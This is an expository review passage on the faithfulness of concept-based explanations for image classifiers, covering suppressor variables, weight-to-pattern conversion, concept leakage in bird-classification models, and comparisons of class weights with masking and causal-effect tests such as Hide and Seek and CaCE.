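Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested what happens when the images that define the concepts change. They kept one scene classifier fixed and explained it twice, using concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Their simplest method fits a sparse weighted sum of the human concept labels to the classifier's predictions. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three of the ten scenes that they drew at random:

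| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The classifier was the same in both columns, so the differences come from the images. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. The weights depend on which combinations of concepts appear in each collection.

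Concept activation vectors also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts that both contain, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, although each detected its concept well in its own collection. The two vectors might still rank the same photographs similarly, because quite different directions can give similar scores when features vary together. But a post-hoc model that uses concepts from another collection might get different scores, and therefore different weights, if the concepts came from a different one. Bird models that learn their concepts from CUB's own photographs avoid this problem.

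Even within one collection, the choice of example images matters. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied vectors that separate a fixed set of concept images from N randomly chosen ones. They showed mathematically, and confirmed on four kinds of data, that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, so using four times as many random images about halves its typical fluctuation. Adding random images is a useful remedy because they are easy to obtain, but it does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of concept images, which are often scarce. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that importance scores based on such vectors often disagree between neighbouring layers of the same network.

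Training depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices, so a different seed gives a different model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained their models with ten seeds and reported a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for accuracy on the birds, but did not report how much the weights varied. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much CGIM varies between seeds.

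The closest evidence comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained ten concept bottleneck models with different seeds and kept those with nearly the same class and concept accuracy as the best one. For each model, they listed the ten concepts that most influenced its predictions over the whole dataset, then counted the different concepts across the lists. They also built ten models with a method that rewards differences in the concept scores. The last column below shows the same count calculated for ten random lists, assuming the usual 112 concepts for CUB and 85 for the animal dataset.

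| Dataset | Identical lists | Different seeds | Trained to differ | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 10 | 51 | 63 | 68 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 10 | 43 | 59 | 61 |

Changing only the seed produced top-ten lists that were closer to random than to identical. The concept scores were more stable. For two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the scores from models with different seeds had an average cosine of 0.80. Much of the variation in the lists may come from the class weights, although the study did not separate their effect from that of the scores. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also found moderate changes in bird classifiers without a bottleneck. Two networks fine-tuned with different seeds had an average concept similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks whose initial training had used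 different methods.

Explanations can differ widely between equally accurate models, as Feng and colleagues showed by training models to differ. One model recognized beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another relied on chewing teeth and small size, and gave "strong" a negative weight even though beavers are labeled strong and the model correctly predicted that label. In a third, the largest contribution came from the absence of hands.

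Two of the CUB models that Panousis and Marcos compared identified 69.7% and 69.6% of the birds, although the concepts that the second model selected for each photograph were present far more often.

Because different weights can give the same predictions, someone who finds a weight on "jungle" suspicious can switch to an equally accurate model that relies on it less. But someone could also train many models and publish only the one whose weights best match the attribute table. Feng and colleagues warn against such cherry-picking and suggest choosing the selection rule in advance or reporting all the models.

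## Why weights that separate classes need not describe them

Even when only one set of weights is best, it can contradict a correct description of the class. Each entry in the attribute table describes a single concept, such as how often redstarts have a black crown. The class weight for "black crown" also depends on the other concepts in the model, because it measures how much the redstart's score changes when the black-crown score rises and the other concept scores stay fixed. If the black-crown score helps correct an error in another concept score, its best weight can be negative even for a bird that always has a black crown.

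### A negative weight for a property the bird has

In an invented example, a model has to tell American redstarts from blackpoll warblers. Both species have a black crown, but only the redstart has a black throat. Half of the photographs of each species were taken in deep shade, which makes everything look darker and adds 1 to the scores for both "black crown" and "black throat".

| Photograph | Score for black throat | Score for black crown | Throat − crown + 1 |
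|---|---|---|---|
| Redstart in sun | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redstart in shade | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Warbler in sun | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warbler in shade | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The throat score alone cannot separate the species, because a redstart in the sun and a warbler in the shade both score 1. The crown score alone is useless, since it takes the same values for both species. Subtracting the crown score from the throat score removes the effect of the shade and identifies every bird. The best classifier therefore gives "black throat" a weight of 1 and "black crown" a weight of −1, with a bias of 1.

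The throat score is s + d, where s is the signal (1 for a redstart and 0 for a warbler) and d is the noise (1 in shade and 0 in sun). The crown score is d, apart from a constant that the bias cancels. The classifier subtracts the crown score from the throat score, which leaves (s + d) − d = s. Statisticians call a variable like the crown score a suppressor, because it is unrelated to the class but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable.

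The size and sign of a suppressor's weight depend on the noise. If shade added only 0.5 to the crown score, the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) would give the crown a weight of −2, twice the size of the throat's weight. If the second concept were "white belly" and shade lowered its score, the weight would be positive.

The redstart is labelled 1 for both concepts, so the cosine between its labels and the weights 1 and −1 is 0. Centring the labels and weights over the two species, as recommended earlier, raises the cosine to 0.71. The classifier makes no mistakes and the labels are correct, but the agreement is still imperfect.

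### Turning weights into patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on brain recordings to distinguish two experimental conditions, then assume that the sensors with large weights pick up the brain's response. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

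In one example, two conditions differ only in the first of two channels. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter is a list of weights for extracting a signal from the recordings. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so nobody can tell from a single weight whether it is there for the signal or the noise.

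Their formula turns a filter into a pattern. In this report's notation, and for one class at a time, it is

a_jk = Cov(u_j, s_k) / Var(s_k) = Σ_i Cov(u_j, u_i) θ_ik / Var(s_k)

Cov is the covariance over many photographs, which is positive when two numbers tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. Var is the variance. The pattern value a_jk is the average change in the score of concept j when the score of class k rises by one.

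Over the four photographs above, the throat score has a variance of 0.5, and the crown score and the class score each have a variance of 0.25. The covariance between the throat and crown scores is also 0.25. The pattern is therefore:

- **black throat:** (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.25 = 1
- **black crown:** (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.25 = 0

The zero is correct because the crown does not distinguish the two species. The pattern also has a cosine of 1 with the centred labels, which are 0.5 and 0.

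Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated 64-channel datasets whose true pattern they knew. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distracting second signal 60%, and random noise 30%. The table gives the correlation between each classifier's weights and the true pattern.

| Penalty on the weights | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Absolute values | 0.65 |
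| Squares | 0.76 |

After conversion, the patterns from these classifiers reached values between 0.96 and 0.99. The unconverted weights were also consistently large in a group of channels that contained only the distracting signal, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake.

The absolute-value penalty, which makes concept models sparse, did not solve the problem here, because a classifier with few nonzero weights may still need some of them to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues also caution that a pattern is only as good as the classifier's estimate of the signal, so an inaccurate classifier's pattern may not be worth interpreting.

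### Suppressors in other explanation methods

Later work found the same problem in methods that explain more complicated models. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived mathematically the importance that each method assigns to the features in a task with one informative feature and one suppressor. Several popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, gave the suppressor some importance. Patterns and a few other methods that account for correlations in the data gave it none.

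Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to models considered interpretable because they are simple, such as linear and sparse ones. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may subtract an age-dependent baseline, which gives age a weight even though it is unrelated to the disease. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject could play the same role in photographs.

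A suppressor does matter to the model's calculation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that the interplay between variables is vital to a model's performance, and that variables can together provide information that none provides alone. The weight of −1 on "black crown" correctly describes how the classifier works, and setting it to zero would cause mistakes, but it is wrong as a description of what redstarts look like.

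The difference matters to anyone who edits a model. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a watermark that gets high importance in an image classifier. The model may use the watermark as a shortcut because it appears more often in one class, or it may use it to remove the watermark's effect on other features. A shortcut fails when the watermark disappears, while a model that only corrects for the watermark may work just as well without it. The importance score cannot distinguish these two uses. The same doubt applies to a weight on "dining table" in a model that recognizes wine glasses. Deleting that weight would help if it is a shortcut but could do harm if it is a correction.

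### Comparing patterns with the attribute table

To compare patterns instead of weights, one would run the model on many photographs, calculate a_jk for every concept and species, and compare the resulting table with the centred attribute table. The formulas suggest some adjustments for a concept model, which are derived here and not published:

- **One class at a time.** Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for several outputs together, but it requires outputs that are not weighted sums of one another. With 112 concepts and 200 species, some class scores must be weighted sums of others, plus a constant.
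- **Centred class scores.** The constants that distort the cosine also change the class scores and therefore the patterns. Subtracting the average of all the class scores from each one, photograph by photograph, removes them.
- **A common scale.** Pattern values grow with the scale of the concept score, so the scores need the same standard deviation before anyone compares concepts within a species.

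Patterns also avoid the problem of interchangeable weights from the previous section. Weight pairs for black throats and orange wings that produce the same class scores, such as (2, 0) and (5, −3), also give the same pattern, because the pattern depends on the weights only through those scores.

For the same reason, a pattern cannot show which concepts the model relies on. With weights of 2 for "black throat" and 0 for "orange wing", both concepts have the same pattern value, even though changing the wing score would not affect the prediction.

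Haufe and colleagues note that one can approximate the pattern by using the true class in place of the model's output. The weights then drop out of the calculation, and the pattern is proportional to the difference between a concept's average score in photographs of the species and its average score in all photographs. If the concept scores were exact, this difference would equal the centred entry of the continuous attribute table, apart from small effects of unequal numbers of photographs. Good agreement between the pattern and the table would therefore show that the scores and predictions are right on average for each species, but it would not make the weights a correct description.

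There seems to be no published comparison of class-weight patterns with an attribute table. The closest work concerns concept activation vectors. These are usually the weights of a linear classifier, so the same problem arises earlier, when the vectors are computed. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) replaces these weights with patterns. For yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the average of the features of images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

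Pahde and colleagues controlled the concepts in their images so that they would know each concept's true direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon-like birds in which a single body part defines each class. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the patterns were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. But the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. A post-hoc concept bottleneck relies on scores that detect the concept, so replacing its vectors with patterns could make the scores less accurate.

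*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods fit each concept separately, so a pattern for "black throat" may include orange wings if the two usually occur together. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), results on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines land and water birds with land and water backgrounds, improved steadily as researchers moved from the weights of a linear classifier to the difference of averages.

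### When a concept score identifies the species

In the redstart example, the throat score still responds to throats, although shade distorts it. A concept score can also suffer from leakage, meaning that it carries information about the species that has little to do with the concept.

Suppose that three species all have curved beaks, but a model's score for "curved beak" is always 0.6 for species A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C. The small differences come from other features of the birds, such as the colour of the head. A linear layer can identify all three species from this one score:

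| | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for curved beak | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bias | −180 | −245 | −320 |
| Class score if the concept score is 0.6 | **−240** | −245 | −260 |
| Class score if the concept score is 0.7 | −250 | **−245** | −250 |
| Class score if the concept score is 0.8 | −260 | −245 | **−240** |

These weights only represent where each species lies on a scale that distinguishes species. A reader would wrongly conclude from them that a curved beak counts against A, makes no difference for B and counts in favour of C. Correcting the score by hand would not help, because setting it to 1 to confirm the curved beak would make the model answer "C" for every bird.

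A concept does not have to be relevant to the classes for its weights to separate them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that leakage can produce high class accuracy even when the concepts are uninformative or empty.

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage for each concept in CBM-Bench with a formula from earlier work:

leakage_j = max(0, I(u_j, y) / H(y) − I(label_j, y) / H(y))

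H(y) is the uncertainty about the species before seeing the concept, and I is how much the concept reduces it. For 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.64 bits. If 40 of the species have a curved beak, the correct yes-or-no label provides 0.72 bits, or 9% of the information needed to identify the species. A score with a different value for every species provides 100%, so its leakage would be 0.91.

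Joint training and labels shared by a whole species both encourage leakage, because each rewards concept scores that identify the species.

### What remains when each score comes from a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of this extra information in bird models. They first used probes, new linear classifiers that predict the species from a finished model's concept scores. They tested a jointly trained concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model. For each concept, the embedding model has a score and a list of 16 numbers, and it computes the class from these lists. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

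| Model | Concept labels in training | Model itself | Probe on concept scores | Probe on the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Same for the whole species | 72.6 | 69.0 | |
| Concept embedding | Same for the whole species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | Separate for each photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | |
| Concept embedding | Separate for each photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |

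The embedding model's concept scores do not fully account for its predictions. Most of the missing information is in the lists, which a chart of concept scores would not show. For the ordinary bottleneck, the gap is small and may come from differences in training. But its concept scores contain far more information about the species than the human labels for individual photographs, which predict the species with about 37% accuracy.

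To find out how this information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that compute each concept score from the best-matching location in the photograph. They varied how much of the photograph could influence the features at each location, and trained the models only on concept labels assigned to whole species. They then used a probe to measure how well the scores identify the species.

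| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so the largest patch covers about 2% of each image. Restricting the scores to patches of this size removed much of the information about the species and brought species accuracy close to what the human labels support. Also training the 33-pixel model to predict the species raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

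The drop from 72% to 43% does not measure leakage alone. The shape of a whole bird is a legitimate concept, but a small patch cannot show it. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that the networks may differ in more than patch size.

Restricting the area also did not ensure that a score was based on the right part. When a concept was present and the model detected it, the researchers checked whether the patch that produced the score lay within about 34 pixels of the relevant part.

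| Part named by the concept | Trained on labels for whole species | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The head is often enough to recognize a bird, and when the labels described whole species, the model used it as a proxy for the body, wings and tail. The model did this less when the labels described individual photographs, although tails and legs remained difficult, perhaps because they are small.

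Blurring the relevant part was another test of this. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the blur lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on average, about twice as much as blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would not have seen why.

Saralajew and colleagues also turned the predicted concepts into yes-or-no answers and applied the nearest-label rule from the previous section, which uses the labels as its weights. The rule identified 70.5% of the birds from the embedding model's concepts, about as many as a probe with learned weights.

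These weights match the attribute table perfectly and classify well, but the scores they multiply hardly respond to the parts they are named after. Weights can therefore agree perfectly with the table even when leakage is severe.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Ordinary photographs make it hard to separate a concept from the species, because nearly every blue jay has a blue crown. SUB, the set of altered synthetic birds described earlier, breaks the link between concept and species with 768 combinations, each pairing a species with one of 32 attributes.

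Image generators often fail to produce a blue jay with a yellow crown when asked for one. Bader and colleagues therefore generate the blue jay alongside a species that naturally has a yellow crown. The two images share everything at first. The program then gradually lets them diverge, linking only their most similar regions, and finally generates each independently. When people checked the results, each attribute was correct at least 90% of the time.

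The benchmark tests whether a model detects the new attribute and whether it detects that the old one is gone. Bader and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, all of which did poorly, and models that match images with text. The image-text models had to choose the best description from a group, such as all crown colours. They found the new attribute more often than chance, but less than half the time. They did worse than chance at detecting that the old attribute was gone, so they tended to report a blue crown that was no longer there.

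Some of the failures may occur because the images are artificial and look unfamiliar to the model. But the errors towards the species' usual attribute are what one would expect if the score depends on the species. If a blue jay's score for "blue crown" stays high when its crown is yellow, the class weight on "blue crown" multiplies a score that is closer to a blue-jay detector than a blue-crown detector.

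### Telling the causes apart

Refitting the class weights on exact concept scores would show how much of the disagreement between weights and attribute labels comes from inexact scores. In the redstart example, exact scores would not change with the shade, so "black crown" would no longer need a negative weight. Exact yes-or-no scores would also remove the small score differences that identified the three species with curved beaks.

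Some suppressors would remain even if the scores were exact. Song sparrows have streaked breasts at all ages, while chipping sparrows have them only when young. Suppose half of the photographs of each species show young birds, and all the young birds but none of the adults have yellow mouth corners. A streaked breast without yellow corners then means a song sparrow, but a streaked breast with yellow corners could belong to either species. Weights of 6 for "streaked breast" and −3 for "yellow mouth corners", with a bias of −3, give a song sparrow probability of 95% in the first case, 50% in the second, and 5% for an adult with a plain breast. The negative weight on yellow corners helps separate the species even though yellow corners are equally common in both and every score is exact.

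This kind of suppression requires variation within a species, so it cannot arise in the independent version of Koh and colleagues' model, where every training photograph of a species has the same concept values. The weights in that version can still differ from the table for the reasons given in the previous section.

On CUB, the workers' answers are the closest thing to exact scores for individual photographs, but they contain errors too. Fitting a linear classifier to these answers and comparing its weights with the attribute table would show how much disagreement remains without a network's errors, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

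Patterns and edited images help to identify the cause. The table shows the results one would expect from the examples above.

| Why the weight disagrees with the table | After refitting on exact scores | Pattern from the model's own scores | Concept score when only that property changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scores share noise, such as shade | Disagreement disappears | Agrees | Changes |
| A real property acts as a suppressor | Disagreement remains | Agrees | Changes |
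| Concepts usually occur together | Disagreement can remain | Agrees | Changes |
| The score recognizes the species | Weight usually changes | Agrees | Barely changes |
| The score measures something unrelated | Weight usually changes | Disagrees | Barely changes |

A suppressor has a pattern value close to zero and a weight that is not, whereas a concept with a near-duplicate can have a large pattern value and a weight of zero.

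Patterns do not show whether a score depends on the species rather than the attribute. If a model gives every blue jay a high score for "blue crown" because it is a blue jay, both the average scores and the pattern match the attribute table. Detecting this requires images in which the crown does not match the species, and SUB provides such mismatches for only 32 attributes.

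## Comparing weights with the effect of hiding a concept

One can compare class weights with the classifier's own behaviour as well as with the attribute table, which describes the classes. If a large weight on "black throat" means that a model relies on black throats, then covering the throat in a photograph should make the model less likely to predict "redstart". The same explanation can pass one comparison and fail the other.

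Suppose that most training photographs of tables also show a dog, and that a model has learned to recognize tables by the dogs. An explanation that gives "dog" the largest weight for "table" is right about this model, even though it contradicts every human description of a table. Anyone who hopes to repair the model by deleting a misleading weight needs that explanation, because one that lists "flat top" and "four legs" would match the descriptions but misstate what the model uses.

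Readers may still prefer the second. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations may seem more understandable when they match people's expectations, and that choosing them for this reason introduces bias. They therefore treat understandability and faithfulness to the model as separate requirements.

### Weights that describe an imitation

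When a concept model is the classifier, it uses its class weights to calculate its predictions. Researchers also use concept models to explain other networks, by training a concept model to reproduce a network's predictions on many images. The weights then describe the concept model, which may reach the same predictions differently from the network.

Suppose a network recognizes tables by a watermark that appears mostly in photographs with dogs, and the list of concepts includes "dog" but not "watermark". The imitation may give "dog" a large weight and match the network's predictions on nearly every photograph. Covering the dog would change the imitation's prediction but not the network's.

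A concept-based model can imitate a classifier exactly and still have meaningless concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. The label-free method computes both its concept scores and its class scores with linear layers. Two successive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the right class weights can often reproduce an ordinary classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and its score for "table" is 3z₁ + z₂. Two concepts named "contract" and "inheritance" have the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Weights of 2 and 1 then give 2(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂ for every image.

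Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, by replacing the concepts with either random strings of letters or words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The linear concept models still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. Schmalwasser and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-100 when they replaced concept vectors with random directions. Accuracy approached that of the original network as they added directions, and real concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions.

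Tapli and colleagues conclude that linear models bypass their concepts entirely, which is too strong when there are fewer concepts than features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 112 bird attributes limit which weighted sums the model can compute. This limit may partly explain why Aysel and colleagues' bottleneck was so much less accurate than the ordinary network. The 2,500 random strings outnumbered the 2,048 features of the network used for ImageNet100, so they imposed no such limit.

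As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with two layers and a non-linear step between them that sets negative values to zero. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts now matters. But a score may still not measure the concept it is named after. The concept bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues also compute their scores non-linearly, and those scores often reflect the species instead of the attribute.

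The non-linear step lowers accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues also train the class weights to match the outputs of an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. The model therefore partly imitates a classifier that has no concepts, which is another reason its weights might rely on leakage. Tapli and colleagues say leakage in these models needs further study.

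They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each image, they turn the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and calculate their entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law terms. On the birds, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms, both close to the maximum of 4.61. The check therefore separates relevant concepts from Roman law terms much less clearly on the birds than on ImageNet100.

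### Hide and Seek

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared post-hoc concept weights with the effect of hiding a concept in the image. They explained three networks, each trained on two datasets. For CelebA, the classes were "attractive" and "male", with 26 other facial attributes as concepts. For COCO-Stuff, they used 20 object classes and 103 concepts from Broden.

The reference value for a class and a concept is the average drop in the network's probability for the class when the concept's region is painted black, measured over 100 images that show the concept. If covering the mouths of smiling people lowers the probability of "male" from 0.9 to 0.7 on average, the reference value for "smiling" and "male" is 0.2. This method gave 52 values for CelebA and 2,060 for COCO-Stuff.

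They then compared three kinds of explanation with these values: TCAV, the class weights of post-hoc concept models that imitate the network, and a new method of their own, also called Hide and Seek. The new method needs neither concept labels nor access to the inside of the network:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, finds the 50 images that best fit a description of the concept.
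2. The method divides each image into patches and selects those that fit the description unusually well, about 7% of them.
3. It tries seven ways of hiding these patches, such as blurring them or painting them black, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
4. It averages the drop in the class probability over the images and divides by the standard deviation of the drops, so that erratic results count for less.

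The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's values and the reference.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, ViT | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Post-hoc weights, ResNet-18 features | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Post-hoc weights, SigLIP | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
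| Post-hoc weights, CLIP | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The post-hoc weights are a poor guide to these networks. On CelebA, unrelated rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so most of the post-hoc results are only one or two standard deviations above zero. COCO-Stuff has more pairs, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02, so the SigLIP and CLIP versions are clearly better than chance, but still weak. Both estimates assume that the pairs are independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

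These correlations do not show that post-hoc weights misdescribe the post-hoc model itself. Tokas and colleagues treat the method as a way to imitate another network, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained their model on the correct class labels and used it as the classifier. Testing those weights would require running the post-hoc model on masked images. Tokas and colleagues also do not report how often their imitations gave the same answers as the networks, so the low correlations could come from poor imitation or from imitations that matched the networks' answers but relied on different concepts.

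Another problem is that the reference value depends on how much masking changes the concept score, while the class weight does not. The two can therefore rank concepts differently without either being wrong, as with weights and contributions. It would be fairer to multiply each weight by the change in its concept score before comparing it with the reference value.

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV and post-hoc weights divide by the change in the concept, but they leave this step out because the size of the change depends on which example images define the concept.

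Using probabilities adds another distortion. With two classes, a 3-point drop in the correct class's score lowers its probability from 73% to 12% if it led by 1 point, but by less than 0.1 percentage points if it led by 10. A concept that appears mostly in easy images can therefore have a large weight but a tiny reference value.

### Does the reference favour the new method?

Hide and Seek and the reference both hide part of an image and measure the drop in probability, so a high correlation between them is unsurprising. Tokas and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with another experiment in an appendix. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a new network at each level. As the blocks became more common, the networks relied on them more and on the real concepts less, so a good method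 should give the real concepts smaller values.

They averaged the absolute values over all concepts and correlated this average with a measure of how well the network did without the blocks. Hide and Seek had correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, while TCAV had 0.27 and −0.42. The three post-hoc versions ranged from −0.84 to 0.71 on CelebA and were all negative on COCO-Stuff. The paper gives inconsistent details, mentioning both four and eleven levels, and both accuracy on clean images and the gap between two accuracies.

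This is a partial answer. Hide and Seek detects that a network has stopped relying on the real concepts in general. But the experiment cannot test whether a method ranks the right concept first, which the main comparison measures, because shuffling the names of the concepts would leave the average unchanged. The average size of the weights is also a doubtful measure for an imitation. In one post-hoc version, the weights became very large when the network could no longer classify clean images.

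The method also benefits from tuning. Tokas and colleagues chose the number of images by comparing results with the same reference values, and they recommend SigLIP because its results agreed best with those values on CelebA. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP, while preparing the text vectors the same way, lowers the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA from 0.62 to 0.24, below TCAV's 0.32. Without that preparation, the correlation with CLIP is 0.41. However, the method still did better than the others when it used images from two other face collections instead of CelebA's own, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.46.

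### What a black mask changes

A mask removes everything in a region, while a concept is often only one property of that region. Covering a smiling mouth also hides any lipstick and part of any beard. Covering blond hair hides its length and shape along with its colour, so the drop in probability measures the importance of hair in photographs of blond people and cannot separate "blond" from "wavy". Covering the redstart's throat would not show whether the model relies on the throat's colour.

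The colour of the mask matters too. Black paint over black hair removes the texture but hardly changes the colour, whereas over blond hair it changes both. Tokas and colleagues also note that a flat black patch is unnatural and may affect the network's output for reasons unrelated to the concept. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, explain that if accuracy falls on masked images, the cause may be the missing feature or the strangeness of the image. This problem is hard to avoid, because retraining on masked images makes them familiar but produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

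Covering only one region misses some of the ways a classifier can rely on concepts. If a redstart's black throat and orange wings are each enough to identify it, covering either one may barely change the probability, so both look unimportant even though covering both would change the answer. A mask also cannot hide something that is missing, and the absence of a white throat may count in favour of a redstart. Tokas and colleagues add that the method does not work for concepts without a location, such as lighting.

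The COCO-Stuff reference values have further problems because a program drew the masks. Tokas and colleagues chose the program's detection settings by comparing its boxes with human ones for concepts that are also COCO classes. The best settings gave an average overlap of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, but concepts without human boxes could not be checked this way. Tokas and colleagues also removed 27 of Broden's 170 concepts after finding that many of the example images had wrong labels. TCAV and one of the post-hoc versions learn from Broden's example images, so any remaining wrong labels would lower their correlations.

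### Changing a concept instead of covering it

A better test would change only the concept and leave the rest of the image intact. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is an image and E is the average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent, instead of selecting images in which it is already present or absent. In the paper's example, photographs of bicycles often contain cars, but the classifier doesn't use the cars. Its average output for "bicycle" is higher in photographs with cars, but editing the cars out doesn't change the output, so the causal effect of cars is zero.

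The first test used computer-drawn bars, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. The network learned to ignore the colour, and changing it had no effect. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, possibly because it counts only the direction of an effect, so a tiny effect in the same direction in every image is enough for the maximum score.

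Photographs are harder to edit than bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that in this case generates images from a list of random numbers, a class label and a concept label. Switching the concept label while keeping the numbers and the class fixed gives a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. The average difference between the classifier's outputs for such pairs estimates the concept's causal effect.

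The table compares this estimate with the effect of changing the images directly. In the second dataset, the researchers pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The "simple difference" is the average output for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

| Classes and concept | Share with the concept in each class | Direct change | Generated pairs | Simple difference | TCAV |
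|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bar, red | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Horizontal or vertical bar, red | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Woman or man, blond hair | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Woman or man, blond hair | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

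The estimates from the generated pairs are close to the effect of the direct change in every row. The TCAV column is not directly comparable with the others, because a TCAV score of 0.5 means no overall direction. The evidence is weaker for blond hair, because its "direct change" also comes from an image generator, StarGAN.

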